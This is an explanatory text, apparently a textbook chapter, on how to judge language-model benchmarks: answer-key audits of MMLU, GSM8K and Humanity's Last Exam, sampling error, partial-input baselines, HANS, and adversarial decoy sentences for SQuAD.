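Liu and colleagues completed the worksheet for BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a 2022 benchmark that initially combined 15 existing datasets. All three papers described their choices more fully than they justified them. For example, the SuperGLUE paper presents one dataset as a test of causal reasoning but does not define causal reasoning or explain how it contributes to general language understanding. HELM's makers reused BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions from real users,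 to measure social bias among other things, without arguing that such questions would reveal bias. Their new bias measure counts how often a model's output uses words associated with different demographic groups and compares the counts with an even split. Liu and colleagues found little explanation of why an even split is the right standard.

The analysis covered only the papers that introduced the three benchmarks, so it may have missed evidence published elsewhere. A missing justification doesn't prove that a measurement is bad, but anyone who relies on the score must find or produce the evidence for it.

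### Where the items come from and what they leave out

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) proposed that a benchmark should be valid, have reliable labels, include enough items to detect differences that matter, and discourage socially biased systems. They knew of no simple test for validity but set minimum conditions. The items should reflect the full range of language people use in the setting and offer a plausible way to test everything the task involves. They should also contain few enough unintended clues that a system can't approach human scores without the relevant skills.

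None of the usual sources of items meets these conditions by itself. Questions from a product's real users reflect what those users think it can answer. Experts tend to write items about the linguistic phenomena they study. Crowdworkers produce many repetitive, easy items. Some benchmark makers keep only the items an existing model gets wrong, which ensures a hard test but may remove whole skills that the model has already mastered. This filtering also lets a new model score well simply by making different mistakes from the old one.

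When benchmark makers reuse items, they also take on choices made for another purpose. In Bean and colleagues' sample, 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some items from earlier ones, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable because calculators are not allowed. A model's score on AIME problems would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers.

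A benchmark's name can hide gaps in what its items cover. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney et al., 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. A user describes a job in ordinary words, and the tool retrieves the items that seem closest to it. A language model acting as judge rated 86.7% of the items retrieved for writing Python functions as relevant, compared with 34.6% for JavaScript and 10.0% for Go. A company that writes software in Go would learn little from a high "coding" score built from these items. The differences were smaller for fiction, where 75.9% of retrieved items were rated relevant to writing a fantasy story and 51.7% to writing a historical one.

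These percentages describe the items that the tool retrieved, and they depend on the judge. When Diddee and colleagues had practitioners rate relevance in other searches, chance-corrected agreement among them ranged from 0.10 to 0.29, and on one set of searches the model judge gave much higher ratings than they did. Small gaps may therefore mean nothing, but the gap between Python and Go is hard to explain by a lenient judge.

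Someone without such a tool can list the parts of the construct before looking at the benchmark items, then sort a hundred random items into those parts. If a part has few or no items, any claim based on the score should say so.

### Wrong accepted answers

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from law to virology, which students compiled from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, then whether the answer key gave that option. They found errors in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions. Because the subjects differ in size, the team's estimate for the whole test was lower, at 6.49%.

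The errors were spread very unevenly across subjects. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions had an error, most often a wrong answer key. Some College Chemistry questions were missing their last option because part of a long question had become option A. In Formal Logic, one answer key had (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

Audits since then have covered older benchmarks and much harder ones. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised samples from 15 older benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0 and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) covers two datasets for translating sentences into formal logic. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic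 fields. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists corrections to a set of advanced mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted.

| Benchmark | Audit | Questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | 5,700 | errors in an estimated 6.49% of the full test |
| GSM8K | Vendrow and colleagues | 300 | 26 removed as badly written, 1 key corrected (9%) |
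| FOLIO and MALLS | *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* | 275 and 100 | errors in about 42% of each |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues | 2,500 | 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 350 | 135 corrected, 12 removed (42%) |

The rows are not comparable, because the auditors counted different things. The 73% for Humanity's Last Exam covers every question that did not pass unchanged, including those the experts found seriously ambiguous and 689 that they could not settle, so it is not the share of wrong answers. Vendrow and colleagues give an error rate of 5% for GSM8K in their introduction, but the counts in their results work out to 9%. They also found problems in up to 30% of the examples in three reading benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0. Most of these questions allowed more answers than the key listed. Others made little sense, such as "What isn't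 the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker wrote by changing one word of an original SQuAD question. Rajpurkar and colleagues had found only seven errors in 100, but they were looking only for supposedly unanswerable questions that the paragraph did answer.

The way auditors choose items also affects the error rate they report. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several language models and reviewed only the questions that at least one model got wrong. This saves much work but misses any faulty item on which every model's answer matches the key, so their rates are minimums. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a correction of a test on long documents, started from questions that one system had answered confidently but been marked wrong on. It acknowledges that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured".

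Statistical methods can also guide the search for faulty items. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used models that jointly estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability. An item that strong systems fail more often than weak ones fits these models badly, possibly because its answer key is wrong. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land also traced errors that benchmark makers had copied from older datasets, so a benchmark's sources are worth checking for known mistakes. No detection method seems to be complete, however. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared several on GSM8K, and none found every invalid question.

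Flagging suspect items helps repair a benchmark, but estimating its error rate requires a random sample. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. Seven errors in 100 random items are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. A reader who checks 50 random items and finds no errors can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 6%.

Correcting a benchmark can change scores substantially. Accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points on the corrected logic datasets, and by an average of 7 to 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from the correction method, since the experts who settled the new answers had seen attempts by language models. Cleaning a benchmark can also expose real failures. Most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested in early 2025 still failed some clean, simple items from old benchmarks, although many researchers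 had assumed that the last few errors on those benchmarks were label noise. In one item, a person stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink", and most models failed to identify what got full of ink.

Some items have no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich", on which reasonable people disagree. A system that has learned how annotators usually vote can match the answer key on such items more often than a person who gives an honest opinion.

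### What the format and the scoring rule demand

A correct answer can be marked wrong because of its wording or format. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 21.1% required output in a fixed structure, which may itself be difficult for models to produce. The reviewers recommend testing the format separately, letting the system try again after a formatting mistake, and checking by hand any program that extracts answers from longer responses. Multiple choice can inflate scores because some guesses will be correct. With four options, a system that can solve 20% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 40%.

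A score also depends on how the system was prepared. HELM fixed the prompt and gave every model five worked examples. The BoolQ and SuperGLUE papers leave such choices to the user, so two SuperGLUE scores may come from quite different tests.

These effects can be hard to separate from errors in the answer key, as the comparison of rankings by Gema and colleagues shows. On MMLU's Human Sexuality questions, they report that one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.37 on all the questions and 0.94 on the sound ones, while GPT-4 scored 0.91 and 0.43. Removing faulty questions can't explain changes that large unless more than half the questions were faulty, and Virology was the only subject with that many. The scores on all questions came from HELM, so a difference in prompting or in extracting the answers seems a more likely cause.

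A change of format can change how models rank, even when the topic stays the same. Diddee and colleagues found that some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came close to last when they had to complete passages about it. Format may not be the only reason, because the multiple-choice questions asked about the gods, while the paper's example passage is about how to study ancient Hinduism.

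### GSM8K as a worked audit

GSM8K appeared in 2021 and became one of the most widely used tests of language models. Bean and colleagues applied their own checklist to it, starting with the definition. They found the task clearly defined as school mathematics problems that need basic arithmetic. GSM8K's makers called the problems useful for probing "informal reasoning" and attributed their difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Because weakness in either skill could cause a wrong answer, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires.

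The problems also require calculation, which the makers did not want to measure. They gave their model a calculator, but other people may run the test without one and get scores that aren't comparable. Bean and colleagues suggest letting systems answer with an expression, such as 3 × (14 + 2), and having the scoring program calculate the result.

Annotators wrote the items from scratch, which avoids the problems of reuse. They worked from varied starting prompts, and other people checked the items. The reviewers would add reworded versions of the questions, a marker string to help developers keep the file out of training data, and a private set of problems. They suspect that contamination has raised scores over time, since some models did worse on newly written problems of the same kind. The original paper did not analyze models' errors, but later researchers did.

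They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics questions, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more justification. This seems right, but it rests mainly on what the benchmark's makers reported. Vendrow and colleagues read the problems and found flaws that the original checks had missed. In one problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a man then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls".

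A system can score above 91% even though 9% of the items are flawed, because only one of the 27 flawed items had a wrong key and a system can often guess what the writer of a muddled question meant. But the flaws make scores near the top hard to interpret. If two models score 95% and 97%, the difference may come from how they guess at muddled questions, and a reader would have to see the items to know.

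### Sampling error

Suppose now that the items and answers are sound, and a system gets 90% on 1,000 of them. Another 1,000 from the same source would probably give a slightly different score. If the items are independent, the standard error of a proportion p over n items is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.9 points, or roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. The same score on the 146 test items of WNLI, the smallest task in GLUE, would have an interval of nearly 5 points either way.

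Reading tests usually ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. With groups of m questions and a correlation of r between answers in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The interval widens by a factor of √1.8, from 1.9 points to about 2.5, and the 1,000 questions carry as much information as 556 independent ones. Larger groups increase the variance more. With 10,000 questions drawn from 50 articles, 200 per article, a correlation of just 0.05 would make them equivalent to about 900 independent questions.

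Comparing two systems on the same test requires a different calculation, based on the items that only one of them gets right. Suppose a test has 1,000 independent items, and system A alone is right on 30 of them and system B alone on 20. A leads by one percentage point, with an interval of about 1.4 points either way, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Model rankings on MMLU's Virology questions were even more fragile. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th to joint first, but only 43 questions remained, and a single question separated first place from fifth.

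Detecting small differences between very good systems requires very large tests. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to tell 80% accuracy from 81%, but that telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. In a talk on the paper, Bowman said such a test would cost a million dollars or more.

None of this is evidence about construct validity. The formulas include the score, the number of items and the correlation within groups, but not the content of the items. If one person called the same 1,000 items a test of school arithmetic and another called them a test of general intelligence, both would correctly report 90% plus or minus 1.9 for the same system. The interval estimates the score on more items of the same kind, and a fault they all share doesn't average out. If a cue in the wording adds five points to the score, a test a hundred times as long will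 narrow the interval to about plus or minus 0.2 points, but the score will still be five points too high.

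## Testing whether part of the question is enough to answer it

A careful audit can miss a cue in the wording because each item that contains it may be sound. For example, a hypothesis with the word "nobody" may be fine on its own, but someone who reads a hundred random items may not notice that nearly every hypothesis with that word is a contradiction. A better way to look for such cues is to hide a part of each item that a system should need and count how often a system still gives the accepted answer. Researchers call the resulting score a partial-input baseline.

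*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the first four of these steps. The last two put the result in context.

1. Choose the part to withhold, such as the premise in an NLI item or the question in a multiple-choice test.
2. Remove that part from every item, in the training set and the test set.
3. Train a new system on what is left. With a large language model, it is also possible to skip the training and prompt the model with the reduced items.
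4. Test the system on the reduced test items.
5. Compare its score with chance and with the score for always giving the most frequent answer.
6. Score the full system, which sees whole items, separately on the items that the baseline got right and the items that it missed.

### NLI without the premise

Six printed examples were too few to show whether MNLI's labels can be predicted from its hypotheses alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this on the whole dataset and on its predecessor SNLI, whose premises are photo captions. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and short sequences of words, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always choosing the most frequent label would score 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on genres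 from the training data and 52.3% on unfamiliar ones, compared with about 35% for that baseline.

The cues therefore carry over to new genres almost unchanged, so the equally steady scores of Williams and colleagues' model are weaker evidence of understanding.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. For two of the datasets, people were asked to write the hypotheses. For five, people only labelled existing pairs, and programs converted the other three from datasets for different tasks.

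| Dataset | How its makers got the pairs | Approximate size | Hypothesis only (%) | Most frequent label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written to order | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | written to order | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | converted | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | converted | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | labelled | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | labelled | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
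| SICK | labelled | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | labelled | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | labelled | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | converted | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

In the ADD-1 row, the hypothesis-only score of 85.3% comes from a network that gave the same label every time. Without the comparison with the most frequent label, that score could be mistaken for evidence that the hypothesis alone gives away the answer.

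The hypothesis-only network beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of the ten datasets. Its gains, as a proportion of that baseline's score, were largest on the two datasets that people had written on request. Poliak and colleagues saw no other clear trend by method of construction, but the results did differ by size. All six datasets had at least 25,000 pairs, and the other four were smaller. Those four may have no cues in the hypothesis that predict the label, or they may be too small for a network to learn them.

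On SPR, the hypothesis-only network even beat the best published system, which used both sentences and scored 80.6%. One of SPR's hypotheses is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and anyone who knows what judges do could guess that this is true. Poliak and colleagues accepted that such background knowledge may be part of understanding language, although NLI is supposed to test what follows from the premise. They were more worried about systems that had only learned statistical quirks of the dataset.

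### Where the telltale words come from

Gururangan and colleagues traced many of the cues to the instructions. SNLI's workers had to write the same three kinds of sentence as MNLI's, and the instructions gave an example of each for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

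Many workers seem to have followed the example. To write something that had to be true, they made the caption vaguer, so "animal", "outdoors" and "at least" became signs of entailment. For something that might be true, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For something false, they used a negation or an activity, often sleeping, that ruled out the one in the caption. Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

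No single word accounts for much of the 67%, because even the most revealing words are fairly rare, but some predict the label very reliably. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found that 99.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 85.2% of those that mentioned "video games".

Language models now write many datasets, and their text contains similar patterns. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT-based classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The classifiers reached 86% accuracy on Mistral's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on hypotheses written by human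 workers. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions.

Checking individual items would not have revealed this. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human workers' labels, so GPT-4's dataset was better by that measure.

Labelling conventions can also create cues. In some recent benchmarks, a system receives the record of an AI agent's failed task and must identify the step where the agent went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that use only a step's position in the record. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In the others, the label followed a convention, usually marking the point where the agent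 gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step was almost always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, position hardly helped.

Gururangan and colleagues explained why deleting every item that the baseline solves may not fix a benchmark. If benchmark makers deleted every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain in entailed and neutral items and become a cue for those labels. They would also lose items that test real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

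### Reading comprehension without the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran two baselines on each of five reading benchmarks. For the passage-only baseline, they gave each passage a random question. For the question-only baseline, they replaced the passage, in some cases with random words that had the possible answers scattered among them.

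On several benchmarks, systems answered many questions correctly with part of the input missing. bAbI has 20 tasks built on short stories that a program generates from templates. Systems given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of them. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, one system scored 55.7% without the story and 52.5% with it. On Who-did-What, where the answer is a person in the news, one system scored 67.0% on whole items and 52.2% without the real question.

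SQuAD did much better on this test. QANet's F1 was 79.1 with both the passage and the question, 14.8 with only the passage, and 4.0 with only the question. On CNN, a set of news articles with the names replaced by codes, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 38.3% with only the passage and 25.6% with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging RC [reading comprehension] task".

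Part of SQuAD's advantage comes from its format. Who-did-What offers 3.5 candidate names per question on average, so guessing alone would get nearly 30% right, while a random span from a SQuAD paragraph is almost never the answer. Still, the result rules out the possibility that a system reaches its SQuAD score without using both the question and the passage. The system could, however, merely be looking for a span near words from the question, a weakness that other researchers had already exposed in 2017 by adding misleading sentences to the paragraphs.

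### Multiple-choice questions with only the options

For current models, the same test usually means showing the options without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) prompted four language models this way on three benchmarks, giving them 5 to 25 examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most frequent answer. The best result was on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short text. Llama 2 picked the right one of four continuations 58.5% of the time without seeing the text. People had written the right continuations and a program had generated the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answer.

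Models could also have memorised the test. To check, the researchers showed them questions with four blank options, or with the right answer in all four places, so that only a model that remembered the letter of the correct option could do well. None did much better than they would have by always choosing the most frequent answer.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. When a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of its test items and tested on the other half.

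| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options only, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |

Two of these benchmarks were meant to improve on others in the table, but in both, the options alone reveal more about the correct answer. MMLU-Pro's makers had a language model write extra wrong options to make MMLU harder. GoldenSwag's makers selected HellaSwag items partly to make them harder to answer from the options alone, and models that had only been prompted did succeed less often that way.

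Given only the answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without training and 41% with it. The higher score is the better estimate of how much the options reveal, but a model that has never trained on such items may be unable to use all of that information.

Models can sometimes answer a good item without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 more recent models only the answer options and read some of the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. One ARC question is about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers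 changed the engine to a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer from the options. In other cases, models worked out what the question must have been and answered that, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a tool that flags an item only if language models find the answer from the options alone and guess the missing question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, models could solve 83% of the items from the options alone, but the tool flagged only 6%. In Social IQa, a test of everyday social reasoning, more than a fifth of the items still had shortcuts.

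The drop on TruthfulQA may make the benchmark look better than it is. BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model that reconstructs a question from its options may have memorized it. In addition, a language model judges whether the reconstructed question matches the original, and the best one agreed with human annotators on only 82% of a validation sample.

### Free answers in place of options

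Removing the answer options from a benchmark also removes any cues they contain. But free-form answers have been hard to score, because a program that compares strings will reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Chandak and colleagues recommend "answer matching", in which the model is given the question without the options and writes its own answer. A second model then compares that answer with the accepted one to judge whether they mean the same thing.

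One experiment compared scoring methods on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. It measured each method's agreement with the program on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple choice reached 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right options for problems it couldn't solve without them. A large language model that judged answers without seeing the accepted answer reached 0.72. Answer matching, in which the model does see the accepted answer, reached 0.97, even with a very small model as the matcher.

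Free answers also changed the ranking of several models on other benchmarks. But without their options, many multiple-choice questions make no sense or have several good answers, so benchmark makers have to rewrite or drop them, which may leave parts of the subject uncovered. Free answers also test something slightly different, so someone who wants to know whether a model can recognise the best of four proposed diagnoses has a reason to keep the options.

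### Scoring the easy and hard items separately

Gururangan and colleagues called the items that their baseline solved "easy" and the rest "hard". Suppose, for example, that an NLI test has 10,000 items and three equally common labels. A model gets 90% of the items right, and a hypothesis-only baseline gets 67%. The model scores 95% on the 6,700 easy items, which is 6,365 right answers. Its other 2,635 right answers come from the 3,300 hard items, so it scores about 80% on those.

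The 90% score supports a claim about how often the model gives the accepted label on items of this kind, but not about whether the model needed the premise.

The 67% describes the dataset, but it doesn't mean that 67% of the items contain a cue, because the baseline would get a third of them right by guessing. If it has a reliable cue for a share c of the items and guesses on the others, then

c + (1 − c)/3 = 0.67

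and c is about 0.5. On that assumption, roughly a quarter of the easy items are lucky guesses.

The 95% is almost no evidence that the model compares the two sentences, since the baseline got all of those items right without the premise. The 80% is much better evidence. A model that used only the baseline's cues would score 0 on the hard items, not the 33% expected by chance, because the baseline's cues or guesses led to the wrong label on all of them. So the model must be using something else, though that could be another shortcut.

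Hard items can be hard for reasons other than a lack of cues, including mistakes in the answer key, so the 15-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much the model depends on cues. If 500 of the 10,000 labels were wrong and the baseline missed 400 of those items, a model that got every correctly labeled item right and every mislabeled item wrong would score 98.5% on the easy items and 88% on the hard ones.

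The real figures for SNLI are close to the invented ones. In 2018, three strong systems scored 92% to 93% on the easy items and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems "rely heavily" on cues in the hypothesis. They may, but the cues their baseline found can't explain scores of about 70% on the hard items. In 2020, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested newer systems on the same hard items. BERT scored 90.5% overall and 80.3% on the hard items, and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more training, scored 91.7% and 82.7%. RoBERTa beat the best 2018 system by about 5 points overall and 10 on the hard items.

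### A low baseline does not rule out shortcuts

A baseline can only find cues in the part that it sees. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with an altered version of SNLI, in which they put one code word before each premise and another before each hypothesis. The pair of code words determined the label:

| Premise begins with | Hypothesis begins with B | Hypothesis begins with D | Hypothesis begins with F |
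|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word can go with any of the three labels, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. But a system given both code words can get every item right without using the rest of either sentence.

Feng and colleagues then looked for cues of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on hypotheses alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had missed. For example, the classifier correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it was given the word "camera", probably because children in captions tend to smile at cameras. The number of words that the premise and hypothesis share is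 another cue that no hypothesis-only baseline can detect.

The baseline may also be too weak to find cues that are there. An untrained model's score of 23% on MMLU-Pro would have seriously understated how much the options reveal.

### A high baseline does not prove that the full system uses the shortcut

A baseline that sees only part of each item has to rely on cues in that part, but a system that sees the whole item may not. The baseline's success therefore shows that a cue exists, and finding out whether the full system uses it takes a further test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks for judging agents' failures.

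Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI items that a simple system had answered correctly. The new premises changed the right label while the hypothesis stayed the same. RoBERTa got about 73% of the new items right, so it usually followed the premise, but it got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

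Results for other datasets vary. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced premises with unrelated ones from the same dataset, which makes neutral the right label in almost every case. They counted how often a system changed its answer on items it had first labelled entailment or contradiction. Systems trained on RTE, one of the small NLI tasks in GLUE, changed their answer at least 97% of the time. Systems trained on MNLI changed theirs only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often kept a label that the new premise did not support. On SQuAD 2.0, with the passage or question swapped in the same way, systems nearly always changed their answer. The worry about MNLI scores is therefore partly justified, at least for systems trained on MNLI.

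In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) assembled 820 multiple-choice questions in pairs. The questions in each pair have the same two options but different right answers, so a model that ignores the question can get no more than half of them right. The 12 models they tested ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on the original benchmarks. In the BenchMarker study, removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models. On average, the models did no better on those items than on the others.

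Cues in the options therefore don't seem to determine which model comes first. They could still raise every model's score by a similar amount. That would matter little when choosing between two models, but a great deal when reporting that a model knows 90% of a subject.

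## Changing the items to expose a shortcut

Srikanth and Rudinger's test with rewritten premises is a small example of a more general experiment. To find out whether a system relies on a cue, researchers write items for which the cue and the ability being tested lead to different answers, then check which answer the system gives.

1. Name the suspected cue and write down the answer it would lead to.
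2. Write items on which that answer is wrong, and matching items on which it is right.
3. Keep everything else the same, including vocabulary, length and format.
4. Give the items to people, to check that the changed ones are clear and no harder.
5. Compare the system's scores on the two kinds of item, and check whether its wrong answers are the ones the cue predicts.

### HANS and the matching of words

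"The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "The actor saw the lawyer", though the two sentences contain the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI systems would miss this because they judged entailment by matching words. They described three heuristics that a system might be following, from the broadest to the narrowest.

| Heuristic | The premise entails | Right for | Wrong for |
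|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

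Training on MNLI encourages a system to learn these rules. The training set has 2,158 pairs for which lexical overlap gives the right label and only 261 for which it doesn't. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a system could label them correctly with another shortcut.

The team's test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 sentence pairs. For each heuristic, the team wrote five templates in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it doesn't, and used a program to generate 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in any order. This kept out hypotheses like "The book read the student", which a system could reject just for being absurd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in the relevant constructions.

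They then trained four systems on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT had already learned from a large amount of other text. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both counted as "not entailed", and guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
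|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Averaged over all of HANS, every system scored between 50% and 55%, about what guessing would give. But the scores by label show that the systems answered "entailed" almost every time, as the heuristics predict. BERT did best on the items that were not entailed. It was right about half the time when the item tested whether a clause after a word like "if" or "unless" had to be true, but never when the subject and object had changed places.

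McCoy and colleagues also gave samples of HANS to 95 crowdworkers and to three linguists who didn't know about the project. The linguists scored 97%. The crowdworkers scored 76%, even after the team had excluded another 105 people for missing easy control questions. Crowdworkers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so difficulty alone would not explain why the systems got nearly all the entailed pairs right and nearly all the others wrong.

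### Misleading sentences in SQuAD passages

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that SQuAD systems were looking for a sentence that shared words with the question. They wrote a program that adds a decoy sentence to the end of the passage. It first changes some words of the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. Then it picks a false answer and combines it with the changed question to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any decoys that contradicted the right answer.

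According to one passage, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. In the decoy, a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. With the decoy added, a system called BiDAF changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

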